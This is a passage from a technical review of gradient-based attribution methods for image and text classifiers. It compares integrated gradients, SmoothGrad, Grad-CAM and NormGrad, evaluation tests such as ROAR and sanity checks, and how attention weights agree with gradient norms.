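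They did not test this by tracking the gradients through training. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) offers some indirect support. On individual test images, the gradient norm of the correct class's probability was closely related to the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the network is confident and right. But the paper's derivation of this relationship assumes that the logits' gradients have roughly the same size everywhere. Under that assumption, the softmax alone is enough to make the gradient shrink, even if the logits and middle layers do not flatten. The finding therefore supports the hypothesis for probabilities but does not show whether it holds for anything before the softmax.

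### Removing pixels

Sundararajan and colleagues compared pixel gradients with integrated gradients on 150 random images. They blacked out the 5,000 top-ranked pixels, a tenth of each image, in 50 steps of 100 pixels and recorded the average drop in the top class's score. The drop was larger when integrated gradients ranked the pixels. They also compared the two methods on 100 images with human-drawn boxes around the objects. Integrated gradients placed a larger share of its scores inside the box for 82 of the images, by 8.4 percentage points on average. But a network can legitimately use what lies outside the box. For a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf.

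They warned that images with missing pixels are often unnatural, so the score might drop simply because the network was not trained on anything like them. Blacking out pixels also suits integrated gradients in particular, because it measures contributions relative to a black image.

Unnatural inputs turned out to be a severe problem. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet images with the mean colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, another image classifier, fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. When they trained a new network on images altered in the same way, it reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the information was still in the altered images, and the original network had failed mainly because they were unfamiliar.

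Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore deletes the top-ranked pixels from the training and test images and trains new networks from scratch. Gradients and integrated gradients had looked good without retraining, but under ROAR they did no better than a random ranking on any of three datasets. This result is for signed gradients, which put a pixel with a large negative derivative at the bottom of the ranking. Squared gradients, which rank by size as a norm does, did slightly better than random. Averaging squared gradients over 15 noisy copies of each image did far better.

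ROAR results are less relevant to the network that produced the scores because ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network. If a dog's face and its body both identify the breed, the original network may use only the face. After the face is removed, the retrained network can learn to use the body and stay accurate, even though the scores were right. The poor ROAR results therefore do not show that integrated gradients misdescribes GoogLeNet.

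Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that the shape of the deleted region also matters, because it leaks information about the class, for instance when the hole has the silhouette of the object. Their alternative, ROAD, fills in the missing pixels to reduce this leak and needs no retraining. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) shows that blurring a heatmap usually improves its result under ROAD, although blurring adds no information about the network. *F-Fidelity* (2024) instead fine-tunes the network to reduce the effect of unfamiliar inputs.

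More recent tests are designed to keep the altered image realistic. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, found that ordinary deletion often failed to separate real heatmaps from random ones. They used an image generator to repaint the top-ranked regions to resemble the network's second choice of class, then checked whether the prediction switched to that class. For convolutional networks, the older tests ranked SmoothGrad first, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The repainting test ranked Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another method, highest. This test is not neutral either, because its results depend on what the generator tends to paint in those regions.

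A correct output can be misleading if the network reaches it through different hidden features from those it used on the original image. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) optimised heatmaps for an insertion test, which restores pixels in ranked order and tracks the class's probability. They then silenced the late-layer channels that had supported the original prediction. On convolutional networks, 79 to 82 per cent of the insertion score remained, so most of it came through hidden features that the original prediction had not depended on. Pixel removal and insertion tests can't detect this without measurements from the middle layers.

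### Later work on the baseline and the path

Integrated gradients does not escape the plateau as fully as the 2016 curves suggest. Miglani and colleagues split the scaling path at the point where the logit had completed 90 per cent of its rise, and averaged the results over 2,500 ImageNet images:

| Network | Average α at the split | Length of scores after the split ÷ before it |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.5 |
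| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.7 |

The pixel scores from the plateau add up to only a tenth of the logit's rise, but individual scores can still be large because completeness restricts only their sum. Large positive and negative scores cancel in the total but remain in the heatmap as noise. Dropping the plateau improved results on a pixel-removal test for all three networks. Miglani and colleagues advise users to plot the output along the path before trusting the heatmap.

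Other methods change the weight given to each stretch of the path. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) concentrates on the stretch where the logit changes fastest. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages over baselines placed along the line from the original baseline to the image, and proves this is equivalent to giving gradients nearer the image more weight. On a curve that flattens early, this emphasises the region that Miglani and colleagues found to be noisy. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) divides the change in output at each step among the features, using non-negative weights that sum to one, and aims to find the best choice of weights. Under this scheme, a step across a perfectly flat stretch contributes nothing.

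The dark end of the path has a different weakness. Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline "often pathological" because the path from it begins outside the training data, where training has not constrained the gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues expected GoogLeNet to handle dim images because its training set presumably includes some. It is less plausible that the set includes images at a twentieth of their normal intensity.

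In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) review several comparisons of baselines, including one that found no best choice among black, blurred and noisy images. They argue that a neutral baseline should lie on the decision boundary, where the network favours no class, and give an algorithm for finding one. Their experiments use only synthetic data.

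In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) keep the black baseline but bend the path around regions with large gradients. In a photograph of black jets, the straight path assigned almost no importance to the jets, but the bent path highlighted them. On 100 images from the Pascal VOC dataset, they masked the top-ranked pixels and measured the fall in probability. The bent path scored 0.27, compared with 0.21 for both integrated gradients and gradient times input, and 0.16 for a random ranking. The bent path took about 14 minutes per image instead of one second.

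Their theoretical argument for the bent path is weaker than this result. They state a theorem that, along the ideal path, the absolute scores add up to the absolute change in output, so that no scores cancel. The function f = x₁ − x₂ is a counterexample. Every path from (0, 0) to (2, 1) gives scores of 2 and −1. Their absolute values add up to 3, but the output changes by 1.

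## Image classifiers: pixel gradients compared with feature-map gradients

Pixel gradients are noisy and prone to saturation. A heatmap of them usually has bright pixels scattered over the whole image and only roughly concentrated on the object. Gradients taken at a convolutional layer give smoother maps, but part of the smoothness comes from enlarging a small grid to the size of the image.

### Why pixel gradients look noisy

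In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) tracked a single pixel's derivatives while moving in small steps from a photograph to a very slightly noisy copy. The two images looked the same to a person, and the network classified every image in between correctly, but the pixel's three colour derivatives swung sharply, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, so its gradient stays constant within a region and jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Smilkov and colleagues allowed that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, but conjectured that most of the scatter is meaningless local variation.

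In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) explain why depth makes the fluctuations worse. They built untrained ReLU networks that take a single number as input, with 200 units in each hidden layer, and computed the slope of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the slope resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar slopes. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

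Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the gradients at two typical inputs have a correlation of 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers between the unit being scored and the output. A gradient is a sum over paths through the network, and a path contributes only if every unit along it is active. In a randomly initialised network, the weights of different paths are uncorrelated, so the two gradients correlate only through paths that are active for both inputs. The theorem assumes that half of each layer's units are active for each input and a quarter are active for both, so each layer halves the proportion of one input's active paths that are also active for the other.

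L counts only the layers after the unit, so the theorem gives higher gradient correlations at hidden layers than at the input. The correlation is 1/8 three layers from the output and about one in a million twenty layers from it. Gradients shatter much less in residual networks (ResNets), where shortcuts carry each block's input past the block. With batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer, the correlation in ResNets falls only as 1/√L, so it is typically about 0.1 in a 100-layer network. Experiments with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, showed the same contrast. But the theorem describes networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce shattering, so it can't be used to predict how noisy a trained classifier's heatmap will be.

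### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, adds random noise to the image n times and averages the gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(x + εᵢ), where each εᵢ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

With Inception-v3, the clearest maps came from a σ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. If the fluctuations across 50 copies were independent, averaging would shrink them by a factor of √50, or about seven. Using 50 copies takes 50 backward passes instead of one.

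Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad gave more coherent maps than plain or integrated gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background. They called their explanation of the sharpening a conjecture and acknowledged other possible causes, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

With enough noisy copies of the image, SmoothGrad's average approaches the exact gradient of f blurred by the same Gaussian noise. SmoothGrad therefore measures sensitivity over a neighbourhood of the image rather than at the image itself. The result also depends on whether the norm is taken before or after averaging. If a pixel's derivative is 3 on one copy and −3 on another, the averaged gradient is 0, but the average of the two norms is 3. SmoothGrad can therefore give a low score to a pixel to which the network is very sensitive if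 the derivative's sign changes between copies. Averaging squared gradients, which did well in the retraining test of Hooker and colleagues, avoids this cancellation.

Adding noise can also push pixel values outside their valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces some of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range samples, and reports a proportion as high as 12.62 per cent. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) discusses the variants NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the network's weights instead of the image, and FusionGrad, which adds noise to both.

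### Small changes to the image

If gradients fluctuate this much, an invisible change to a photograph can rearrange its heatmap. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested this on 512 ImageNet images that SqueezeNet, a small classifier, labelled correctly. They randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 8, on a scale of 0 to 255. The predicted label stayed the same and the confidence hardly changed, but on average fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 top-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This was true of plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

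Changes designed to alter the map affected it more than random noise did. In a photograph that the network correctly labelled "trailer truck", Ghorbani and colleagues moved the heatmap's emphasis from the truck to a cloud above it. Random noise rearranged the top pixels without much altering the map's overall shape, which suggests that the coarse pattern is more reliable than the ranking of individual pixels.

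To first order, a change δ in the image changes the gradient by Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate this with the function S = g(w·x), a weighted sum of the inputs followed by a nonlinearity. The relative change in each pixel's gradient is

(w·δ) · g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

If every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w·δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of length 1 spread evenly over d inputs, this sum is √d, or about 388 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one. But in this simple model, every pixel's gradient changes by the same factor, so the pixels' ranking stays the same. Changing the ranking requires several units with different weights, whose slopes change by different amounts.

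The maps differ because the network's sensitivity differs between the two images, and the gradient correctly measures that sensitivity at both. Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that the attribution methods are broken, but the result is a problem for anyone who treats one heatmap as an explanation of how the network handles images of that kind.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM takes the gradient at a convolutional layer, usually the last one. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose this layer because its units respond to object parts and other high-level features but still have positions in the image. Let xₖᵤ be the activation of channel k at location u, gₖᵤ the derivative of the class's logit with respect to it, and Z the number of locations. Grad-CAM first averages each channel's gradient over the grid to get a weight for the channel:

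αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵤ gₖᵤ

It then computes a weighted sum of the activations at each location and discards negative results:

Grad-CAM(u) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ xₖᵤ)

The Grad-CAM score is a signed product, not a norm, and a final ReLU removes its negative values to keep only locations that support the class. In tests on ImageNet, Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest highlighted region and checked it against the object's true position. Leaving out the ReLU raised the error from 59.65 to 74.98 per cent. Replacing the gradients with their absolute values instead lowered the error slightly, to 58.19 per cent, but most ImageNet images contain only one class, so this test hardly penalises a map that mixes classes.

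In the main comparison, which used several crops of each image, Grad-CAM on VGG16 had a localization error of 56.51 per cent and pixel gradients had 61.12 per cent. Selvaraju and colleagues also compared the maps with the network's behaviour by covering patches of 2,510 images and measuring the change in the class score. The rank correlation with Grad-CAM was low, at 0.254, but higher than the 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a variant of pixel gradients that discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass.

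A coarse Grad-CAM map can be enough to find a fault in a classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG16 to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from a search engine, and the model reached only 82 per cent accuracy on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, accuracy rose to 90 per cent.

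Selvaraju and colleagues also altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still highlighted the correct animals. They present this as robustness, but it also means that a map highlighting the right object for a class is no evidence that the network predicts that class.

### NormGrad

Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2019), in *NormGrad*, keep each location's own gradient instead of averaging it over the grid. Their derivation starts from training. Suppose that a layer multiplies the activation vector xᵤ at every location by the same weight matrix W, as a 1 × 1 convolution does. The gradient of the loss with respect to W is then a sum over locations:

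∂L/∂W = Σᵤ gᵤxᵤᵀ

Here gᵤ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output at location u. Each term is a matrix that holds the location's contribution to the weight update. Its size, measured by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), is the product of two vector lengths:

NormGrad(u) = ‖xᵤ‖ · ‖gᵤ‖

Rebuffi and colleagues apply the formula anywhere in a network by imagining an added 1 × 1 convolution whose weights are the identity matrix. This layer leaves the activations and gradients unchanged, so the network needs no modification. In later tests on 50,000 ImageNet images, maps made with the imagined layer at existing convolutions had average correlations of at least 94 per cent with maps made from the real layers.

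The derivation uses the training loss, but the formula works equally well with the gradient of a logit. NormGrad is then the Cauchy–Schwarz upper bound on the magnitude of gradient times activation. Multiplying by the activation norm also cancels the effect of rescaling the whole layer by a constant. Rescaling only some channels can still change NormGrad's ranking, but not Grad-CAM's.

The difference between the two methods is easiest to see in a layer with two locations and two channels. Suppose that the activations are (2, 0) at location 1 and (0, 1) at location 2, and that the head responds to the difference between the locations, with a weight of 3 for the first channel and −4 for the second:

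f = 3(x₁₁ − x₁₂) − 4(x₂₁ − x₂₂)

The first subscript is the channel and the second is the location. At these activations, f = 6 + 4 = 10.

| | Location 1 | Location 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Gradient | (3, −4) | (−3, 4) |
| Hidden gradient norm | 5 | 5 |
| NormGrad | 2 · 5 = 10 | 1 · 5 = 5 |
| Gradient times activation | 6 | 4 |
| Drop in f when the activations become 0 | 6 | 4 |
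| Grad-CAM | 0 | 0 |

The two gradients average to (0, 0), so both of Grad-CAM's channel weights are zero and its map is blank. NormGrad ranks the locations correctly, although its scores exceed the true effects.

NormGrad misranks the locations if the activations at location 2 change to (4, 3). Their norm is 5, so location 2 scores 25 and outranks location 1. But its two channels contribute −12 and 12, which cancel, so removing the location has no effect on f. The score doesn't reflect this cancellation because it doesn't depend on the angle between the activations and the gradient.

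When the gradient is the same at every location, pooling loses nothing, and the two scores differ only by that angle:

Grad-CAM(u) = max(cos(gᵤ, xᵤ), 0) · NormGrad(u)

ResNets and GoogLeNet average each channel of the final feature map over the grid, so a channel's gradient is the same at every location. VGG16 has fully connected layers after its convolutions, so its gradients vary with location, and pooling them discards that variation.

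### Comparing the scores layer by layer

Rebuffi and colleagues first compared the methods by eye at five depths of VGG16, using a picture of a cat and a dog. For the class "tiger cat", Grad-CAM gave a meaningful map only at the last two depths. NormGrad gave one at all five, but it highlighted the dog as well as the cat, because evidence against a class also contributes to the weight update. Taking a small training step before computing the map made it more specific to the cat, but required four forward and backward passes instead of one.

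The longer study, *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020), added measurements from the Pointing Game, in which a map gets a hit if its highest point lies on an object of the chosen class or within 15 pixels of one. The study used the 4,952 test images of Pascal VOC 2007 and a harder subset of images in which the chosen class covered less than a quarter of the picture and another class was present. The table gives each score's accuracy, in per cent, at its best single layer. ResNet-50 has four groups of layers, numbered from the input.

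| Score | Best group in ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, all | ResNet-50, hard | VGG16, all | VGG16, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute gradient | 2 | 83.9 | 70.3 | 86.6 | 66.4 |
| NormGrad | 3 | 84.6 | 72.2 | 81.9 | 64.8 |
| Selective NormGrad | 4 | 87.4 | 77.0 | 86.0 | 72.6 |
| Gradient times activation | 4 | 90.2 | 81.9 | 86.4 | 74.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 90.3 | 82.3 | 86.6 | 74.0 |

Selective NormGrad multiplies each channel's gradient by its activation, drops the negative products and takes the norm of the rest. Always pointing at the centre of the image would score 69.6 per cent on all images and 42.4 per cent on the hard ones.

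Every score in the table did best at a hidden layer rather than at the pixels. Rebuffi and colleagues say that the earliest layer was never the best for any method, but their results list the input as the best place for guided backpropagation on VGG16. Multiplying by the activation norm helped little. NormGrad, which does this, did slightly better than the plain gradient on ResNet-50 and worse on VGG16. Keeping the sign mattered more. On the hard images, gradient times activation, which keeps it, beat NormGrad by about ten points on both networks. But a method scores well in the game by finding the object, whether or not the network relied on it.

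On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM did worse than always pointing at the centre of the image for most layers before the last. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute this to its pooling step, which gives every location the same channel weights, so only the activations can distinguish a cat from a dog. Early activations respond to edges and textures that both animals share. Methods that keep a separate gradient for each location can still use class information from later layers.

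Combining maps from several layers helped some methods and hurt others. On the hard images, it raised the score for gradient times activation from 81.9 to 83.8 per cent with ResNet-50 and from 74.5 to 77.4 per cent with VGG16. NormGrad lost about one percentage point on all images with ResNet-50, and Grad-CAM lost six with VGG16. These figures compare the best of several weighting schemes with the best single layer, so a user who has to choose a scheme in advance may gain less.

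### Resolution and depth

The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has a 14 × 14 grid, so each location corresponds to a square of 16 × 16 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. The last grid of a ResNet is 7 × 7, with squares of 32 × 32 pixels. To make a heatmap, software enlarges the grid, usually by interpolating between neighbouring values, so the result looks smooth even if the network's sensitivity changes abruptly. Thin objects can disappear, and Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that this is why their maps missed bicycles.

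Enlarging the grid also assumes that each location still describes the patch of image beneath it. Every convolution mixes in neighbouring locations, and by the last convolutional layer of VGG16, a location can depend on a 196 × 196 pixel region, which is most of the image. A bright square therefore marks activations that matter, but the pixels that caused them may lie elsewhere. Blurring a heatmap can improve its result in a pixel-removal test without adding information, so enlarged maps may also have an unfair advantage in such tests.

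Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, compared maps at different depths of a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on Pascal VOC. They measured the similarity between the loss gradients of a training image and a test image, then differentiated this similarity, rather than a class score, with respect to the training image's activations. Averaging the absolute derivatives over channels gave an unsigned score much like a gradient norm. The maps grew smoother with depth and kept highlighting the same object until the last group of layers, where the high scores spread over more of the image. The evidence consists of example images, with no measurement across a dataset.

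ResNet-18's final averaging step probably explains the loss of focus, because it makes the gradient at the last activations the same at every location. Just before the last ReLU, the gradient differs between locations only in which units are switched on. The Pointing Game results fit this explanation. In ResNet-50, the plain gradient did best in the second group, while gradient times activation and Grad-CAM, which also use the activations, did best in the fourth.

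A gradient taken at a deeper layer therefore fluctuates less, since it passes through fewer layers, but it shows less detail because the grid is coarser and each location depends on more of the image. A middle layer is a reasonable compromise for an unsigned score, while the last convolutional layer suits scores that include the activations.

### Randomisation tests

A heatmap can look convincing even if it has little to do with what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, working back from the output to the input, and checked whether the maps changed. They did this in 17 steps for Inception-v3 on ImageNet, and also tested small networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing). In another test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had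 memorised more than 95 per cent of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests, so Adebayo and colleagues counted them as passing. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the weights. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to add detail, also failed.

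The results partly depended on the similarity measure. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had been randomised. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high for absolute values, but fell to zero almost at once when the signs were kept. The image itself supplies much of the pattern in these products, and taking absolute values hides that the signs have become random. Grad-CAM passed the test, but on SSIM, an index of structural similarity between images, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation.

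Even plain gradients can trace outlines in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network with one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum. A pixel's gradient depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform region but changes at an edge, so the edge appears in the gradient map whatever the filter's weights are.

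That study did not include NormGrad, but Rebuffi and colleagues (2020) repeated its weight-randomisation test on VGG16 with selective NormGrad and gradient times activation. On three example images, both kinds of map stopped showing the object as the randomisation moved towards the input. Passing this test is weak evidence that a map is faithful to the model, because pure noise that depended on the weights would also pass, and shattered gradients are easy to disturb.

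*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images and the task, so failing it is not conclusive either. The paper redesigned the tasks so that each image contains several objects, for example a digit next to a geometric shape, and only one of them determines the label. A useful map must then highlight that object. When an image contains a single object, even an untrained network's map may highlight it. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed on the redesigned tasks, and the paper concludes that the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

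## Text classifiers with attention: a direct comparison of the two norms

The input gradient norm and the hidden gradient norm are easier to compare in text classifiers than in image models, because text encoders usually produce one hidden vector for every token. Each norm then gives one score per token, so the two rankings cover the same positions. In image models, pixel maps and feature maps have different grids, so one has to be enlarged before the two can be compared.

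Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, computed both norms for classifiers with an attention layer. The encoder of such a classifier turns the token embeddings x₁, …, xₙ into hidden vectors h₁, …, hₙ. The attention layer gives each hidden vector a weight αᵢ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and forms a weighted average, the context vector:

c = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ

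The final layer turns c into the output f. Many researchers had treated the attention weights as a ranking of the words by importance to a prediction. Meister and colleagues measured how well this ranking agrees with each gradient norm.

### The experiment

One encoder was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, and the other was a transformer with two layers and one attention head. The hidden vectors had 128 entries.

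The attention layer computes a score sᵢ for each hidden vector and converts the scores into weights. Softmax makes every weight positive. Sparsemax instead uses the non-negative weights summing to 1 that are closest to the raw scores, so low-scoring positions often get a weight of exactly zero. Some researchers had recommended sparse weights for interpretability because they highlight only a few positions.

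The classifiers labelled film reviews (IMDb) and single sentences (SST) as positive or negative, and sorted newsgroup posts (20News) into hockey and baseball. With softmax, their accuracy ranged from 79 to 91 per cent. For each text, Meister and colleagues computed the normalised Euclidean gradient norms of the embeddings and of the hidden vectors. They also ran leave-one-out tests on both sets of vectors and recorded how much the output changed.

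They compared each set of scores with the attention weights using Kendall's τ. Without ties, τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the mean τ with attention.

| Dataset | Encoder | Weights | Input gradient | Hidden gradient | Input leave-one-out | Hidden leave-one-out |
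|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | BiLSTM | Softmax | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| IMDb | BiLSTM | Sparsemax | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| IMDb | Transformer | Softmax | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| IMDb | Transformer | Sparsemax | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 20News | BiLSTM | Softmax | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| 20News | BiLSTM | Sparsemax | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| 20News | Transformer | Softmax | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
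| 20News | Transformer | Sparsemax | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| SST | BiLSTM | Softmax | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| SST | BiLSTM | Sparsemax | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| SST | Transformer | Softmax | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| SST | Transformer | Sparsemax | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The hidden gradient norm agreed with attention better than the input gradient norm did in all twelve rows. The gap was at least 0.4 for the BiLSTM with softmax, but only 0.08 to 0.17 for the transformer with softmax. Meister and colleagues conclude that attention may identify influential hidden vectors, but that identifying them does not lead to a small set of influential words.

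### How many tokens influence a hidden vector

Their explanation is that each hidden vector carries information from many tokens. To measure this, they differentiated the length of a hidden vector, ‖hₚ‖, with respect to every token embedding, then normalised the norms of these gradients and computed their entropy. On their scale, an entropy of 0 means that one token has all the influence on the hidden vector, and 1 means that every token has the same influence.

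With softmax, the mean entropy for the BiLSTM was 0.71 on IMDb, 0.75 on 20News and 0.93 on SST. For the transformer it was 0.76, 0.48 and 0.73. Sparsemax changed these figures by at most 0.10. An IMDb review has 179 tokens on average, so an entropy of 0.71 corresponds to about 40 equally influential tokens.

One token can still dominate when entropy is high. If one token had 40 per cent of the influence and the other 178 shared the rest equally, the entropy would be 0.73. Entropy also does not predict how well attention agrees with input gradients. On IMDb with softmax, the two encoders have similar entropies, but their values of τ for input gradients are 0.36 and 0.67. Whether a hidden vector mainly represents its own token is a separate question, which researchers have studied more closely in BERT-style encoders.

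### The attention weight inside the hidden gradient

The hidden gradient norm agrees with attention partly because the attention weight is one of its factors. Let u = ∂f/∂c be the gradient at the context vector, and suppose that each score sᵢ depends only on hᵢ and a fixed query vector. A change in hᵢ then affects f in two ways. It changes the average directly, which contributes αᵢu to the gradient. It also changes the score sᵢ, and softmax responds by adjusting all the weights:

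∂αᵢ/∂sᵢ = αᵢ(1 − αᵢ), and ∂αⱼ/∂sᵢ = −αᵢαⱼ for every other position j

Multiplying these derivatives by the hidden vectors and adding them up gives ∂c/∂sᵢ = αᵢ(hᵢ − c). The full gradient is therefore

∂f/∂hᵢ = αᵢ[u + (u·(hᵢ − c))∇sᵢ]

where ∇sᵢ is the gradient of the score with respect to hᵢ. The vector u is the same at every position, so only the second term in the brackets can make the ranking of hidden gradient norms differ from the ranking of attention weights. A τ of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that attention finds the important hidden vectors, because the two rankings are not independent.

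*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) proves a matching formula for token embeddings in a model with a single attention layer and no encoder before it. In each head of this model, the input gradient also has the attention weight as a factor. With a BiLSTM, the input gradient has no such common factor, because the chain rule sums contributions from many hidden positions, each with its own attention weight.

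The results in *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) fit this account. Jain and Wallace compared attention with input gradients for a BiLSTM and for a simple encoder that processes each word separately. On IMDb, the mean τ was 0.37 for the BiLSTM and about 0.65 for the simple encoder. On a question-answering task that requires two supporting facts, the means were 0.17 and 0.84, respectively. They expected higher agreement for the simple encoder and suggested that the BiLSTM's agreement is low because any word can influence any hidden vector.

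Jain and Wallace also cut the gradient at the attention layer, treating the weights as constants, to measure how the output would change if a word changed slightly while the attention weights stayed fixed. At the hidden vectors, this cut removes the second term, so the gradient is exactly αᵢu and the normalised norm is αᵢ. The norm would then agree perfectly with attention by construction.

Meister and colleagues based their experiments on Jain and Wallace's code but do not say whether they kept the cut. They can't have kept it for the hidden gradients, because τ with softmax would then have been 1 instead of 0.77. They may still have kept it for the input gradients. The similar IMDb values of 0.36 and 0.37 don't show whether they did, because the two studies used different scores. Jain and Wallace differentiated with respect to the entry that marks which word is present, which is equivalent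 to taking the absolute value of gradient times input at the embedding.

### Ties under sparsemax

Under sparsemax, a position with zero weight has a hidden gradient of exactly zero, since a small change to its hidden vector alters neither the average nor the weights. Such positions tie for last place in both rankings. Meister and colleagues used τ-b, a version of Kendall's τ that adjusts for ties:

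τ-b = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / √(pairs untied in the first ranking × pairs untied in the second)

Suppose that 10 of the 179 weights in a review are above zero and all different. Pairing each of these positions with each of the 169 zero-weight positions gives 1,690 pairs, and both rankings order all of them the same way. Only 45 pairs have two nonzero weights. Even if the rankings agreed on these no better than chance, τ-b would be 1,690/1,735, or about 0.97. The BiLSTM's 0.98 on IMDb could therefore come almost entirely from the zeros.

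The same ties limit attention's agreement with input gradients. Every word can affect a BiLSTM's output, so the input gradients have no such ties. In this example, all 15,931 pairs are untied in the gradient ranking but only 1,735 are untied in the attention ranking, so τ-b can't exceed √(1,735/15,931), or 0.33. The paper does not report how many weights were zero, so the real limit may differ.

One of Meister and colleagues' main conclusions is that sparsity may make attention a less faithful guide to the inputs. On IMDb, τ between attention and input importance fell as attention became sparser. But the growing number of ties could lower τ even if the model relied on the same words. τ also did not fall in every case, since sparsemax raised it from 0.25 to 0.45 for input gradients with the BiLSTM on SST.

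Another of their results appears to have the wrong sign. They used a version of sparsemax in which a larger parameter λ makes attention sparser, and found correlations of −0.41 to −0.94 between λ and the entropy of the input gradient norms. They take this to show that importance spreads over more words as attention becomes sparser, but the correlations as printed mean that it concentrates on fewer words.

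### Gradient and leave-one-out at the hidden vectors

In the transformer with softmax on IMDb, attention had a mean τ of 0.76 with the hidden gradient norm but only 0.10 with hidden leave-one-out. These figures limit how well the gradient norm and leave-one-out can agree with each other. If there are no ties, attention orders 12 per cent of pairs differently from the gradient norm and 45 per cent differently from leave-one-out. The gradient norm and leave-one-out must then differ on at least 33 per cent of pairs, so their mean τ is at most 0.34.

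To see how this can happen, suppose that a tester removes hᵢ and scales up the remaining weights so that they add up to 1 again. The context vector changes by αᵢ/(1 − αᵢ) · (c − hᵢ), and to first order the output changes by

αᵢ/(1 − αᵢ) · u·(c − hᵢ)

This depends on how far hᵢ lies from the average in the direction of u. The main term of the gradient norm, αᵢ‖u‖, does not depend on that distance. In the following example, each hidden vector is a single number and the output is the average, so f = 0.5·2 + 0.3·1 + 0.2·5 = 2.3.

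| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Hidden value | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Gradient norm, weights held fixed | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Change in f after removal | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

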